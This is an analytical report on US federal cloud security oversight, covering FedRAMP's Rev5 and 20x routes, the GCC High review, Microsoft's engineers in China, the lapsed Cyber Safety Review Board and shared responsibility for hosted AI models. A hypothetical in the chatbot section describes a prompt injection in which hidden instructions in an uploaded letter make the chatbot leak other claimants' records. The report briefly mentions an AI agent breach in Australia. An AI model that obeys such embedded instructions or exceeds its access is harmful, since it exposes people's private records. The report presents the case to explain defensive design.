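The FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022 made security assessments of cloud services reusable, so that a provider such as AWS would not have to answer the same questions for every agency. Once a service has passed, an agency must presume that the assessment is good enough for systems up to the level of sensitivity it covers. Under M-24-15, a 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, an agency can set this presumption aside if it shows that it needs stricter security or finds the assessment "wholly or substantially deficient". According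 to FedRAMP's *Timeline*, the memorandum's main aims for the programme are to approve many more services, create new ways to qualify and automate the process.

FedRAMP accepts none of the risk. It has no contracts with providers and describes its power to enforce the rules as minimal, beyond asking for corrections. In May 2026 it renamed its approval from "authorization" to "certification". FedRAMP now certifies a service, and each agency authorizes its own use of it.

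Reusing assessments also limits what an agency can demand. Under rules from FedRAMP (2026), the benefits agency can ask a provider to explain its evidence, but it can't require more unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and tells FedRAMP. This limit spares providers from answering a different questionnaire for every customer. But if the common requirements leave something out, nearly every agency has the same gap.

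Another weakness is that each agency rates only its own possible losses. If a cloud failure stopped fifty agencies at once, no single agency's rating would reflect the combined loss. M-24-15 suggests that agencies jointly assess the most widely used services, partly to manage risks that one agency's rating can't cover.

### The older route

FedRAMP calls its older route Rev5, after the fifth revision of a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a specific safeguard, such as locking an account after too many failed logins. A provider usually goes through these steps:

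1. It takes the list of controls for the sensitivity of the data it wants to hold.
2. It writes a plan that explains how it meets each control.
3. An outside assessor tests the controls and writes a report.
4. A sponsoring agency reviews the plan and the report, and signs an authorization for its own use.
5. FedRAMP checks that the package is complete and lists the service, so that other agencies can reuse the work.
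6. The assessor returns every year, and the provider sends monitoring data in between.

FedRAMP approval was slow, and the program described itself as "operating in crisis" at the start of fiscal 2025 (FedRAMP, 2025). Final decisions took more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and little more than 350 services had qualified in 13 years. Many providers also had to build a separate government version of their product, with its own staff and infrastructure.

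### The newer route, 20x

FedRAMP announced a route called 20x in March 2025 and opened it to providers generally in the summer of 2026, as FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) explains. The provider reports on Key Security Indicators, short statements of what should be true of a secure service, instead of writing an answer to each control. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46, under headings such as identity, logging, recovery and supply chain. One requires the provider to disable or secure privileged accounts after suspicious activity.

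The provider then writes programs that keep checking whether each statement is true. For a mid-level certification, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated checks for each indicator. The application must show the state of the service within the past seven days, and an independent assessor must have examined it within the past three months. Once certified, the provider supplies regular reports in a format that agencies' software can read and holds quarterly reviews with the agencies. It still undergoes an independent assessment every year. A provider can apply to FedRAMP without first finding an agency to sponsor it.

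FedRAMP 20x is for services built on infrastructure that FedRAMP has already certified, and companies that run their own data centres can't use it. The underlying clouds of AWS, Microsoft and Google, where a fault would affect the most agencies, therefore stay on the older Rev5 route, but they must adopt many of the same new rules from 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, but existing Rev5 certifications can continue until at least the end of 2028.

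FedRAMP also wants 20x to let agencies use ordinary commercial products instead of separate government versions. Agencies would get new products sooner and probably more cheaply, but they would be less separated from commercial customers. For example, the Entra flaw of July 2025 exposed agencies in Microsoft's commercial cloud but probably not those in its separate government clouds.

### One indicator by both routes

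One indicator requires a provider to automate how it manages, protects and regularly replaces digital keys and other secrets. FedRAMP links it to six entries in NIST's catalogue of security controls. The requirement addresses one of the failures behind the Storm-0558 breach, Microsoft's decision to stop replacing old signing keys.

Suppose a company that sells case-management software to the benefits agency promises to replace its signing keys every 90 days. On the older route, the company writes this promise into its security plan. An assessor reads the plan, interviews the engineers and checks the dates on a sample of keys. If the dates are right, the control passes, and the assessor checks again a year later.

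On the 20x route, the company might write two checks. One lists every key each night and fails if any is more than 90 days old. The other tries to log in with a retired key and fails if the login works. The company includes the results in its reports, and the assessor examines whether the checks test what the company says they do.

Suppose the process for replacing keys breaks at a random moment and nobody notices. On the older route, the next yearly assessment would be six months away on average. The nightly check would fail within a day of the first key becoming too old.

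Automated checks can also miss problems. The nightly check covers only keys in the company's inventory. The login test catches only the kinds of mistakes its author anticipated. A test with retired business keys, for example, would have missed Microsoft's mix-up between consumer and business keys. The indicator sets no maximum age for a key, so a company could choose 900 days and pass its own test unless the assessor or an agency objected.

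### The four classes

For each of its systems, an agency separately rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do as low, moderate or high impact. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. If the benefits agency rates exposure of its records as moderate but tampering with payments as high, the system is high impact.

FedRAMP used to certify services at the same three levels. It now uses four classes, which describe how much evidence a provider commits to supply:

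| Class | Typical service | Agency systems it usually suits | Automated checks per indicator (20x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New to government, for trials | Those with very low or negligible risk | Optional |
| B | Light or small-scale use | Most low impact; some moderate or high with extra safeguards | At least one, recommended |
| C | Used across a whole agency | Most low and moderate impact; some high with extra safeguards | At least two |
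| D | One whose failure could cripple an agency or cost lives | Most unclassified systems at any level | At least four, once 20x offers this class |

Class A is meant as a starting point. A provider needs a recent independent review, such as the SOC 2 audit that many software companies already buy for commercial customers, and must address seven of the indicators. Agencies shouldn't use a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class. Class D is still available only through the older route, and FedRAMP published draft requirements for a 20x pilot in October 2026.

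Under FedRAMP's current rules, agencies should not treat the classes as one-for-one replacements for the old levels, because a class shows how much evidence is available, not how secure the service is. A very well protected service may hold only Class A because its owner doesn't want to pay for more reporting. In July, though, FedRAMP (2026) called Class B an updated version of Low and said that Class C replaces Moderate.

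This is more accurate than implying that a certificate measures security, but it makes the legal presumption harder to apply. M-24-15 ties the presumption to an impact level, so an agency with a moderate system could once look for a service certified as Moderate. Class C suits "most" moderate systems and "some" high ones, so the benefits agency must determine for itself whether Class C suits its payment system.

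### Faster handling of AI services

In August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology heads, urgently asked FedRAMP to put AI chat services first. FedRAMP agreed within a week. To qualify, a service has to meet five criteria from FedRAMP (2025):

- It has the features a large organisation needs, such as a single login, automatic creation of staff accounts, permissions by role and live usage figures.
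- It guarantees to separate and protect customers' data. If a model trains on a customer's data, whatever it learns stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the Council recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts with terms already agreed.
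- It can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

Only the guarantee on customers' data addresses a risk specific to AI, which is that a model trained on the benefits agency's files might reveal them to another customer. But the criterion doesn't limit how long a provider can keep the questions agency staff ask, or which of the provider's employees can read them. The agency would have to set those limits in its contract.

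OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list and was scheduled to finish by early November 2025. A six-week government shutdown then stopped FedRAMP from meeting providers. In December, FedRAMP (2025) expected the first three priority services to finish in January and said it would do the outside assessor's job for them itself, which it had never done before.

### Results so far

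The first 20x pilot, for low-impact services, drew 26 complete applications in the summer of 2025. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP had reviewed 13 of them by the end of September, and it initially approved 12 services. The second pilot, for moderate-impact services, had 14 qualifying applications. FedRAMP granted the first approvals on 6 March 2026 and six more by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026). The second pilot was open only to providers that had passed the first, had AI priority or sold tools the programme especially needed, so its applicants were probably better prepared than most.

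On 2 November 2026 FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under the final rules, for the AI search company Perplexity. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gives the position at that point:

| 20x status in early November 2026 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full Class A | 7 | |
| Full Class B | 0 | |
| Full Class C | 1 | Perplexity |
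| Class D | 0 | |
| Pilot Class B | 12 | Gemini for Government |
| Pilot Class C | about 14 | ChatGPT |
| In progress | nearly 100 | Products from Anthropic and Cisco |

The best-known AI assistants in government still hold pilot certifications, which they earned before FedRAMP finished the rules. FedRAMP said agencies were already using the pilot products widely, but it lacked the data to show this.

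These figures show that companies want the new route and that some can complete it quickly, but not whether it makes agencies safer. FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that automated evidence improved security, but it was judging its own programme, and the pilots tested how to collect and review evidence, not how often services were breached. FedRAMP also reported that applications ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing", and that assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deeply to test.

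### When a model runs inside a certified cloud

Putting a model on a certified cloud doesn't make the model certified. A certification covers a defined set of parts, and FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include every part that is likely to handle agency data or affect its security. What that means for the benefits agency depends on how it gets the model:

- If the agency uses the cloud's own model service, the certification covers that service only if the provider has included it. The agency can look this up, because in November 2026 FedRAMP began showing the certified services within each product and the date each became available.
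- If the agency buys a finished AI product that runs on a certified cloud, the product's owner can rely on the existing assessment of the cloud. The owner still has to prove that its own software is secure.
- A product may send files to a model run by an outside company without a certification. The scope rules allow this, but the product's owner must document how it uses the model, why, and what it does to limit the possible harm to agency data.
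- If the agency installs a model on servers it rents, the cloud's certification covers the servers, and the agency has to examine the model in its own authorization.

Suppose an agency buys a claims-summary tool that runs on AWS GovCloud but sends each medical file to an uncertified model elsewhere. The tool's certificate could mislead the agency, because the most sensitive step would take place outside any certified service. FedRAMP's public listings now separate each product's certified and uncertified outside components, which makes this arrangement easier to spot. The listings could also help show which products depend on the same model, if providers describe their components precisely enough.

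Even when a model is within the assessed scope, assessors may not test how it behaves. They can confirm that the tool encrypts medical files and records each request, but none of the 46 indicators requires testing whether an instruction hidden in one of those files can change the tool's summary.

### The Defense Department's impact levels

The Defense Department builds on FedRAMP's assessments and adds requirements of its own. Its impact levels are a different scale from the low, moderate and high ratings, and describe the kind of information a cloud may hold:

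| Level | Information it covers |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other less sensitive unclassified information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as many personnel and medical records |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Information classified up to secret |

The department merged levels 1 and 3 into the others. Higher levels require more separation from other customers. At level 5, for example, a provider must physically separate government customers from commercial ones, and level 6 services connect to the department's secret network.

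This separation means fewer people could attack a hosted model from outside. But the levels grade the data and the infrastructure, so level 5 approval doesn't mean anyone has checked whether a model can resist hidden instructions.

### Which requirements deal with AI

The general requirements still matter for AI services, because intruders often reach them by stealing a login or a key. They match some of the risks much better than others:

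| Risk | Closest requirement | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login of a program | Indicator on secure logins for programs | No |
| Old signing key still in use | Indicator on automatic replacement of keys | No |
| Files and questions copied into logs | Scope rules and the indicator on access to logs | No |
| Model trained on one agency's data reveals it to another | Data guarantee for priority AI services | Yes |
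| Theft of model weights | General rules on encryption and access | No |
| Agent with too much access | Indicator on giving users and devices only the access they need | No |
| Prompt injection | General control on checking input | No |

FedRAMP's requirements address prompt injection least well. Three of its indicators are linked to a NIST control on checking the input a program receives. Checking input works well against SQL injection but not against prompt injection, because a language model can't reliably distinguish data from commands. M-24-15 allows FedRAMP to have experts attack a service as an adversary would, which could include using hidden instructions, but it doesn't require such tests.

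NIST is working on requirements that would fit AI better. It calls them control overlays, which are versions of its control catalogue adapted to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents working together, and the work of AI developers. The overlays will also cover parts of AI systems that the general rules don't single out, such as model weights and training data. (The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with the executive order that introduced "SI".)

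NIST's overlays are behind schedule. NIST proposed them in August 2025 and planned to publish a first draft early in fiscal 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it released only an outline, for predictive models. It then promised in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) to publish the first two drafts by the end of June, but by late October the project page still listed only the outline. NIST plans to cover generative AI next, then developers, then agents, and to publish final versions of all the overlays in 2027. It intends organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so the overlays would bind providers only if FedRAMP or another authority adopted them.

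Agencies are using AI agents without waiting for the overlays. If the benefits agency wants to use one now, it has to write its own safeguards into its authorization, such as barring the agent from changing bank details. It can ask the provider how the agent handles hidden instructions, but if it wants to require test results as a condition of use, its head or a delegate would probably have to determine that there is a demonstrable need and notify FedRAMP.

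## How well are providers' security claims checked?

Several organisations check a big provider's security claims, but all rely mainly on evidence from the provider. If that evidence is inadequate, they find it hard to refuse a service that agencies already use. The best-documented example is GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive unclassified data.

### Five years of questions about GCC High

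The Justice and Energy departments and defence contractors use GCC High. In March 2026 ProPublica published a history of GCC High's security review, based on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor and the department's staff examined it. The application reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show each step information takes through a system and how the system protects it there. Suppose a claims officer at the benefits agency emails a medical file to a colleague. The message passes through several servers, and some may have to decrypt it, for example to check it for viruses. The diagram should show where this happens, because an intruder at one of those points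 could read the file.

Microsoft said that producing such diagrams for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, its email service. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where it encrypted and decrypted data. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams were never as detailed as FedRAMP wanted. Members of the review team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this information.

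In October 2023, a few months after the Storm-0558 breach became public, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. Staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. Conrad told the company it would have to start again if it still wanted approval.

Microsoft sought the Justice Department's support. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, who had approved GCC High in 2020, sided with the company and criticised FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to the review.

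FedRAMP's next director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

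FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The team wrote in its summary that a refusal would affect several agencies that already used the product, and that approval with conditions was better value. FedRAMP attached a report warning agencies about the deficiencies and unknown risks.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft's liaison with FedRAMP, John Bergin, told ProPublica that the programme had no standard for the diagrams, so reviewers could always find something missing. Microsoft also said that FedRAMP had never sent it the team's critical findings, and that the company has since met the conditions of the approval.

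Lorimer (2026), who runs engineering for Microsoft's office software, gave the company's public answer in *Built on Trust*. Lorimer called the reporting flawed and said GCC High had passed an exhaustive review by the Justice Department, accredited assessors and FedRAMP. Lorimer also said that long exchanges and approvals that list remaining problems for the provider to fix are normal for such a large and changing system. Microsoft also undergoes yearly audits, and agencies' technology chiefs can read the full security file.

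Much of both accounts can be true. FedRAMP's team concluded that it couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, and ProPublica agrees that approvals with conditions are common. The missing standard is a reasonable complaint, although other providers apparently managed without one. But Lorimer doesn't discuss the diagrams, the halt in 2023 or the team's lack of confidence. Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him.

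### Why it is hard to refuse a service already in use

Once an agency depends on a service, approving it can be sensible even if the same risk would have justified refusing it before purchase. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that a service has a serious hidden flaw, which would cost the benefits agency $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million. If the agency hasn't bought the service yet, choosing a rival might cost an extra $2 million, so refusal makes sense. Two years later, when all its email and files are in the service, leaving might cost $15 million, so approval looks cheaper, even though the reviewers have learned nothing more about the flaw.

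A provider that expects this has less reason to hand over difficult evidence early. FedRAMP's rules also let agencies use GCC High during the review, and FedRAMP publicly listed the product as "in process", which amounted to free advertising.

There are few other cases to test this explanation against. Conrad's decision in 2023 shows that FedRAMP could refuse a widely used product, but the refusal lasted less than a year. The long delay is weak evidence by itself, because FedRAMP was slow with most services at the time. Amazon and Google supplied the diagrams even though agencies depended on them too, which is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. Microsoft built its cloud partly on decades-old code that its own engineers had struggled to map, so it may have been less able to supply the diagrams, as well as under less pressure to do so. A better test would compare how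 often FedRAMP refuses widely used and little-used services, but there seems to be no public count of refusals.

Waterman has since taken a harder line in public. In July 2026, SC Media reported that he believes companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly shouldn't be allowed to sell to agencies. But the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified the same month that vendors can win cloud contracts before they are certified, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026). This helps new companies compete, but an agency that has already signed a contract has more to lose if the review goes badly.

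### Assessors and the companies that pay them

Providers choose and pay the outside assessors who test their security controls. A former official at GSA, FedRAMP's parent agency, compared this to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. An assessor who reports too many problems may lose the next contract.

FedRAMP knew about this conflict and encouraged assessors to tell it privately what they didn't want to put in official reports. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, did so in 2020, saying it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. Coalfire declined to comment. Kratos denied that it would approve a product it couldn't fully examine, and said Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective plan, which Kratos disputed.

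If the former reviewer is right, the assessors privately gave FedRAMP a warning that was not in the official report. Other agencies see only the official report, so the benefits agency would not have known of the assessors' doubts. GSA says assessors should record such problems as formal findings, and that professional auditors who meet its ethical standards have no inherent conflict of interest. But a former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos told ProPublica, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos "vehemently" denied this and pointed to its accreditation by an independent non-profit body.

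A provider's employees can also mislead an honest assessor. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee who allegedly hid a cloud platform's defects from assessors and told colleagues to conceal the platform's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Accenture.

Several reviews of the same cloud service add less protection than they seem to. At the December 2023 meeting, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept GCC High because the Justice Department and the assessor had already reviewed it. But if all three relied on the same incomplete documents from Microsoft, their agreement provided little more assurance than a single review would have.

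### What two dozen people can check

The government could pay assessors itself or do more of the testing, but FedRAMP has few people to spare. After cuts by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, it has roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million a year, the lowest in a decade. That is about $15,000 for each of the 648 entries on its public list. FedRAMP spent 480 hours on GCC High before the 2023 halt without finishing its review of the email service. Two dozen people, each working 1,800 hours a year on nothing else, could spend that long on 90 services a year.

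FedRAMP's leadership has also been unsettled. In August 2026, GSA planned to reinstate the programme's director during several other personnel changes, according to *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles* (Robles, 2026).

Former staff told ProPublica that FedRAMP is now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA responds that oversight is stronger than in 2020, and that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. That role is narrower than the one in the White House's 2024 memorandum, which called for experts able to "analyze and validate" providers' claims. It also leaves agencies to decide whether a service is secure enough, and they often have too few specialists to do so.

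FedRAMP argues that the automated checks in 20x let it manage with fewer reviewers. Pilot certifications have come much faster than approvals did on the older route. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia congressman, also expects the changes to strengthen security, according to Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*, but the evidence so far is only about speed. No service has yet spent a full year under the 20x rules, which FedRAMP finalised only in June 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*).

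FedRAMP could test whether software can replace reviewers by putting the same services through both kinds of review and counting the flaws each missed. Automation would probably have helped with one of the GCC High problems, since a program can easily count how many days a flaw has gone unfixed. It would have helped less with the encryption question, because someone has to know every route the data takes before a program can check them. In any case, the big clouds that run their own data centres can't use the 20x route.

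### The engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud for nearly a decade. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had US workers with security clearances, called "digital escorts", carry out or supervise the engineers' work.

Many of the escorts knew much less about the systems than the engineers did. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica that if a program named "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the arrangement, replied that audit logs and other safeguards could reveal problems. ProPublica's reports describe a serious risk but no known theft. ProPublica found that Microsoft also used staff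 in China to maintain its lower-cost government cloud, whose customers included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

The formal checks had not made senior officials aware of any of this. Microsoft's 125-page security plan of February 2025 mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel" about two thirds of the way through. According to ProPublica, which obtained a copy, the plan didn't say that these people could be foreigners working abroad. The Defense Department's technology agency accepted it. Microsoft says that it disclosed the arrangement, and that it demonstrated the process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, blamed a failure to ask "the perfect question".

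Once the practice was public, the response was quick:

- Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems in July 2025, and suggested that it would do the same for other departments.
- In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" about a breach of trust, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had done any harm. ProPublica notes that this letter is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract.
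- In September the department limited the work to people from "non-adversarial countries". Escorts must now understand the technology they supervise, and logs must record who did what and from which country, ProPublica reported.
- In December, President Trump signed a law that bars anyone in China and other adversarial countries from accessing the department's clouds (ProPublica).

Agencies' dependence on Microsoft didn't prevent this change, because the company could replace some engineers without any agency having to move its data. Officials may therefore have more power to demand a specific fix than to reject a whole product. But they can only demand fixes for problems they know about, and in this case they learned of the problem from journalists.

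### The loss of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews before it closed. They covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the Lapsus$ hacking group and Storm-0558. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of every Homeland Security advisory committee, including the board. The dismissal memo contained the phrase "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Republican leaders in Congress said the department's new leadership should be free to choose the board's members or decide whether it was the best way to examine intrusions.

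The dismissals stopped an investigation into Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. In *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2025), four senators complained that the public had lost a full account of how those intrusions succeeded. The government also lost experience. In *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (Axios, 2025), a dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to learn how to investigate, and a former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch.

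A senior Homeland Security official said in February 2025 that the department would rebuild the Cyber Safety Review Board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The department still had not done so in November 2026. After a week of outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency, Rosenzweig (2026) pointed out in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that no independent body could test the organisations' own explanations or say whether the outages were connected.

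Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, argues for bringing the board back. Greene led the team that drafted the order creating the board and later served on it, so he has a stake in its reputation, but he is frank about its faults. It couldn't compel companies to cooperate. Many members worked in the technology industry and had to withdraw from cases that involved their employers or rivals. Companies also saw the board as part of CISA, and during the Salt Typhoon attacks some worried that whatever they told CISA's emergency responders would reach the board's investigators. Greene recommends giving the board a limited power to demand evidence, appointing temporary members for particular cases and placing it outside CISA.

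Congress has at least two proposals for a new board. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes one that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September:

| | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 standing members from government and industry | Five, whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm |
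| Power to demand evidence | None | Can subpoena witnesses |
| Subject | Significant cyber incidents | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, including near misses |
| Place in government | Advised the Homeland Security secretary through CISA's director | Would coordinate with the commerce secretary |

A bipartisan bill followed in November. It would also create a cyber and AI review board and safeguards for federal AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

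Markey argues that AI companies have little incentive to disclose their failures. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said the company told the government only on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox.

An investigator with subpoena power could also fill gaps in what is known about cloud attacks. In the ConnectWise case, it could have compared records from Microsoft, ConnectWise and the affected customers, and published how many tenants Storm-0940 entered. It would probably report too late to help during an attack. The board's report on Storm-0558 came out about nine months after the State Department raised the alarm, and Greene thinks reviews should wait until an incident is over so they don't distract responders. But old keys and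 forgotten accounts can stay in use for years, so even a late report can help other providers find theirs.

Markey's bill focuses on AI agents, so it might not cover another theft of a signing key by human hackers. Greene wants a board to examine specific incidents rather than general concerns. That board would not have examined GCC High, because there was no known break-in, although reviewers had doubts about it for years.

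## Who is responsible for what among provider, model developer and agency?

A cloud provider is responsible for the buildings, machines and software it runs, and an agency is responsible for what it puts there and who can use it. The developer of a hosted AI model is a third party that shapes how the model behaves but may have no contract with the agency. The agency is still responsible for its systems under federal law, no matter who makes a mistake, and auditors repeatedly find that agencies carry out only some of their responsibilities.

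### How the line moves between service levels

The industry calls this division shared responsibility. GAO's descriptions of the three service levels show where the line falls at each:

| Part of the system | Rented servers | Rented platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Agency | Provider | Provider |
| Applications | Agency | Shared | Provider |
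| Networking | Shared | Shared | Provider |
| Logins and permissions | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Data | Shared | Shared | Shared |

When the provider and the agency share a duty, each usually does a different part of it. For logins, the provider runs the service that checks a claims officer's password, and the benefits agency closes the account when the officer leaves. The provider is responsible if the service accepts a forged token, as Microsoft's did in 2023, while the agency is responsible if the officer can still log in six months after resigning, because the provider had no way of knowing that the officer had left.

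When an agency hands maintenance to a cloud provider, it also gives up control over when that maintenance happens. An agency that rents servers has to install operating system updates itself, but it can install an urgent one immediately. If it instead uses ready-made software that the provider runs, it has to wait for the provider to install the update.

### Adding the model developer

These three levels don't treat an AI model as a separate part. GSA's June 2026 draft contract clause does, and it divides the companies behind a language model into developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers, according to PubKGroup, which reports on government contracts. One company can fill several of these roles.

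The table below applies this division of responsibility to two ways an agency can get a model. GAO's categories cover the buildings, logins and data. The AI duties depend on which company controls each part, so a contract can assign them differently.

| Duty | Model reached through a cloud's model service | Assistant built into office software |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Provider | Provider |
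| Isolation between tenants | Provider | Provider |
| Identity | Provider runs the login service; agency decides what each person and program can do | Same, but the assistant usually works with the employee's permissions |
| Configuration | Agency, for everything it builds | Provider chooses the defaults; agency changes the settings it is offered |
| Data | Agency decides what its application sends to the model; provider protects what it stores | Agency decides which files staff can open, and so what the assistant can search |
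| Model safeguards | Developer trains the model; provider and agency can add filters | Provider, whichever company developed the model |
| Prompts and tools | Agency or its contractor | Provider writes the standing instructions; agency approves connections to other systems |
| Logging | Provider offers logs; agency turns them on, keeps them and reads them | Provider decides what it can record; agency keeps and reads it |
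| Incident notice | Developer tells provider, provider tells agency, agency tells the government | Provider tells agency, agency tells the government |

The model service gives the agency more control than the office assistant does, but also more work and more chances to make a mistake. With the office assistant, the agency can take complaints to a single company.

Responsibility for the model's safeguards is the hardest to assign. A developer can train a model to ignore hidden instructions, a provider can filter them out, and an agency can limit what the model can do. Training and filtering both sometimes fail against prompt injection, so after a leak each party can plausibly say another should have stopped it.

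### A chatbot that leaks records

Suppose the benefits agency hires a small firm to build a chatbot for its website, using a model from the cloud's model service. Claimants log in, ask about their claims and upload letters. The chatbot has an application identity to look up records. It only needs to read one claimant's record at a time, but during testing the firm asks for access to the whole database because that is quicker to set up. An administrator approves the request, and nobody narrows the access later.

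A claimant then uploads a letter with hidden instructions for the chatbot to look up other claim numbers and include the contents in its reply. The chatbot follows the instructions, and the claimant receives the contents without anyone stealing a password or finding a flaw in the cloud.

The agency could have prevented this most easily. It could have required the chatbot to pass each claimant's own login to the database, which would then have returned only that person's record, even when the model followed a stranger's instructions. The firm is also at fault because it asked for more access than the chatbot needed. The provider could have made narrow access the default or warned the administrator. The model developer could only have made the attack less likely to work.

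The agency is also best placed to detect the leak, but only if it compares the number of records opened with the number of conversations. Suppose the chatbot has 2,000 conversations a day and normally opens one record in each. If the attacker takes 50 extra records a day, the total rises by 2.5 percent, which could pass for a busy day, but over six months the attacker would collect 9,000 records. An alert triggered when records outnumber conversations would catch this on the first day. The provider can see the same requests but doesn't know that each claimant should get only one record. The developer may see nothing if the model runs on the provider's servers.

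The agency would have to report the leak to CISA. If the leak counts as a major incident, the 2014 security law also gives the agency seven days to tell Congress. The firm would have to tell the agency if its contract requires that. The cloud provider may have nothing to report, since its service did what the agency's settings allowed.

### The same questions about ConnectWise

In the ConnectWise attack, intruders used a backup tool's application identities to enter customers' tenants. ConnectWise held the credentials, so it was mainly responsible for preventing the attack. Customers could have limited what the tool could change, but not much of what it could read, because a backup program has to read almost everything. The logins used valid credentials, so Microsoft could have helped only by blocking those that looked unusual.

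Microsoft could see attempts across thousands of tenants, while each customer could see only those against its own. ConnectWise had to warn its customers, but many of them were IT firms serving other organisations, so an agency that had hired one of these firms would have learned of the attack third-hand. If ConnectWise and the IT firm had each taken three days to pass on the warning, the agency would have heard after six days. It would have had a contract with only one company in that chain, the IT firm.

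### The rules agencies must follow

CISA's *BOD 25-01*, a binding directive from December 2024, tells civilian agencies how to set up the cloud products they use. So far, CISA's list of 51 required settings covers only Microsoft 365. The requirements include blocking outdated login methods, turning on audit logs and giving between two and eight people full administrator powers. Agencies had until 20 June 2025 to comply. They must also run CISA's checking tool and report the results, either automatically or every quarter. A senior official can accept the risk of leaving a setting as it is, but the agency must explain this to CISA.

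Under two of the settings, only administrators can register an application or approve its access to the agency's data. This would stop a claims officer from connecting an unknown program, but it wouldn't have stopped the chatbot leak, because an administrator approved the chatbot. None of the 51 settings puts a general limit on how much an approved application can read. The ban on permanent high-level roles exempts service accounts, which programs use.

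In May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued new rules on activity logs, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. They replaced a 2021 memorandum that had made agencies keep large amounts of data with no clear use. The rules also apply to systems that outside companies run for an agency. Logs must show who or what acted, which data they opened or changed, and whether anyone's permissions changed. During a suspected intrusion, agencies must give their logs to CISA and the FBI on request.

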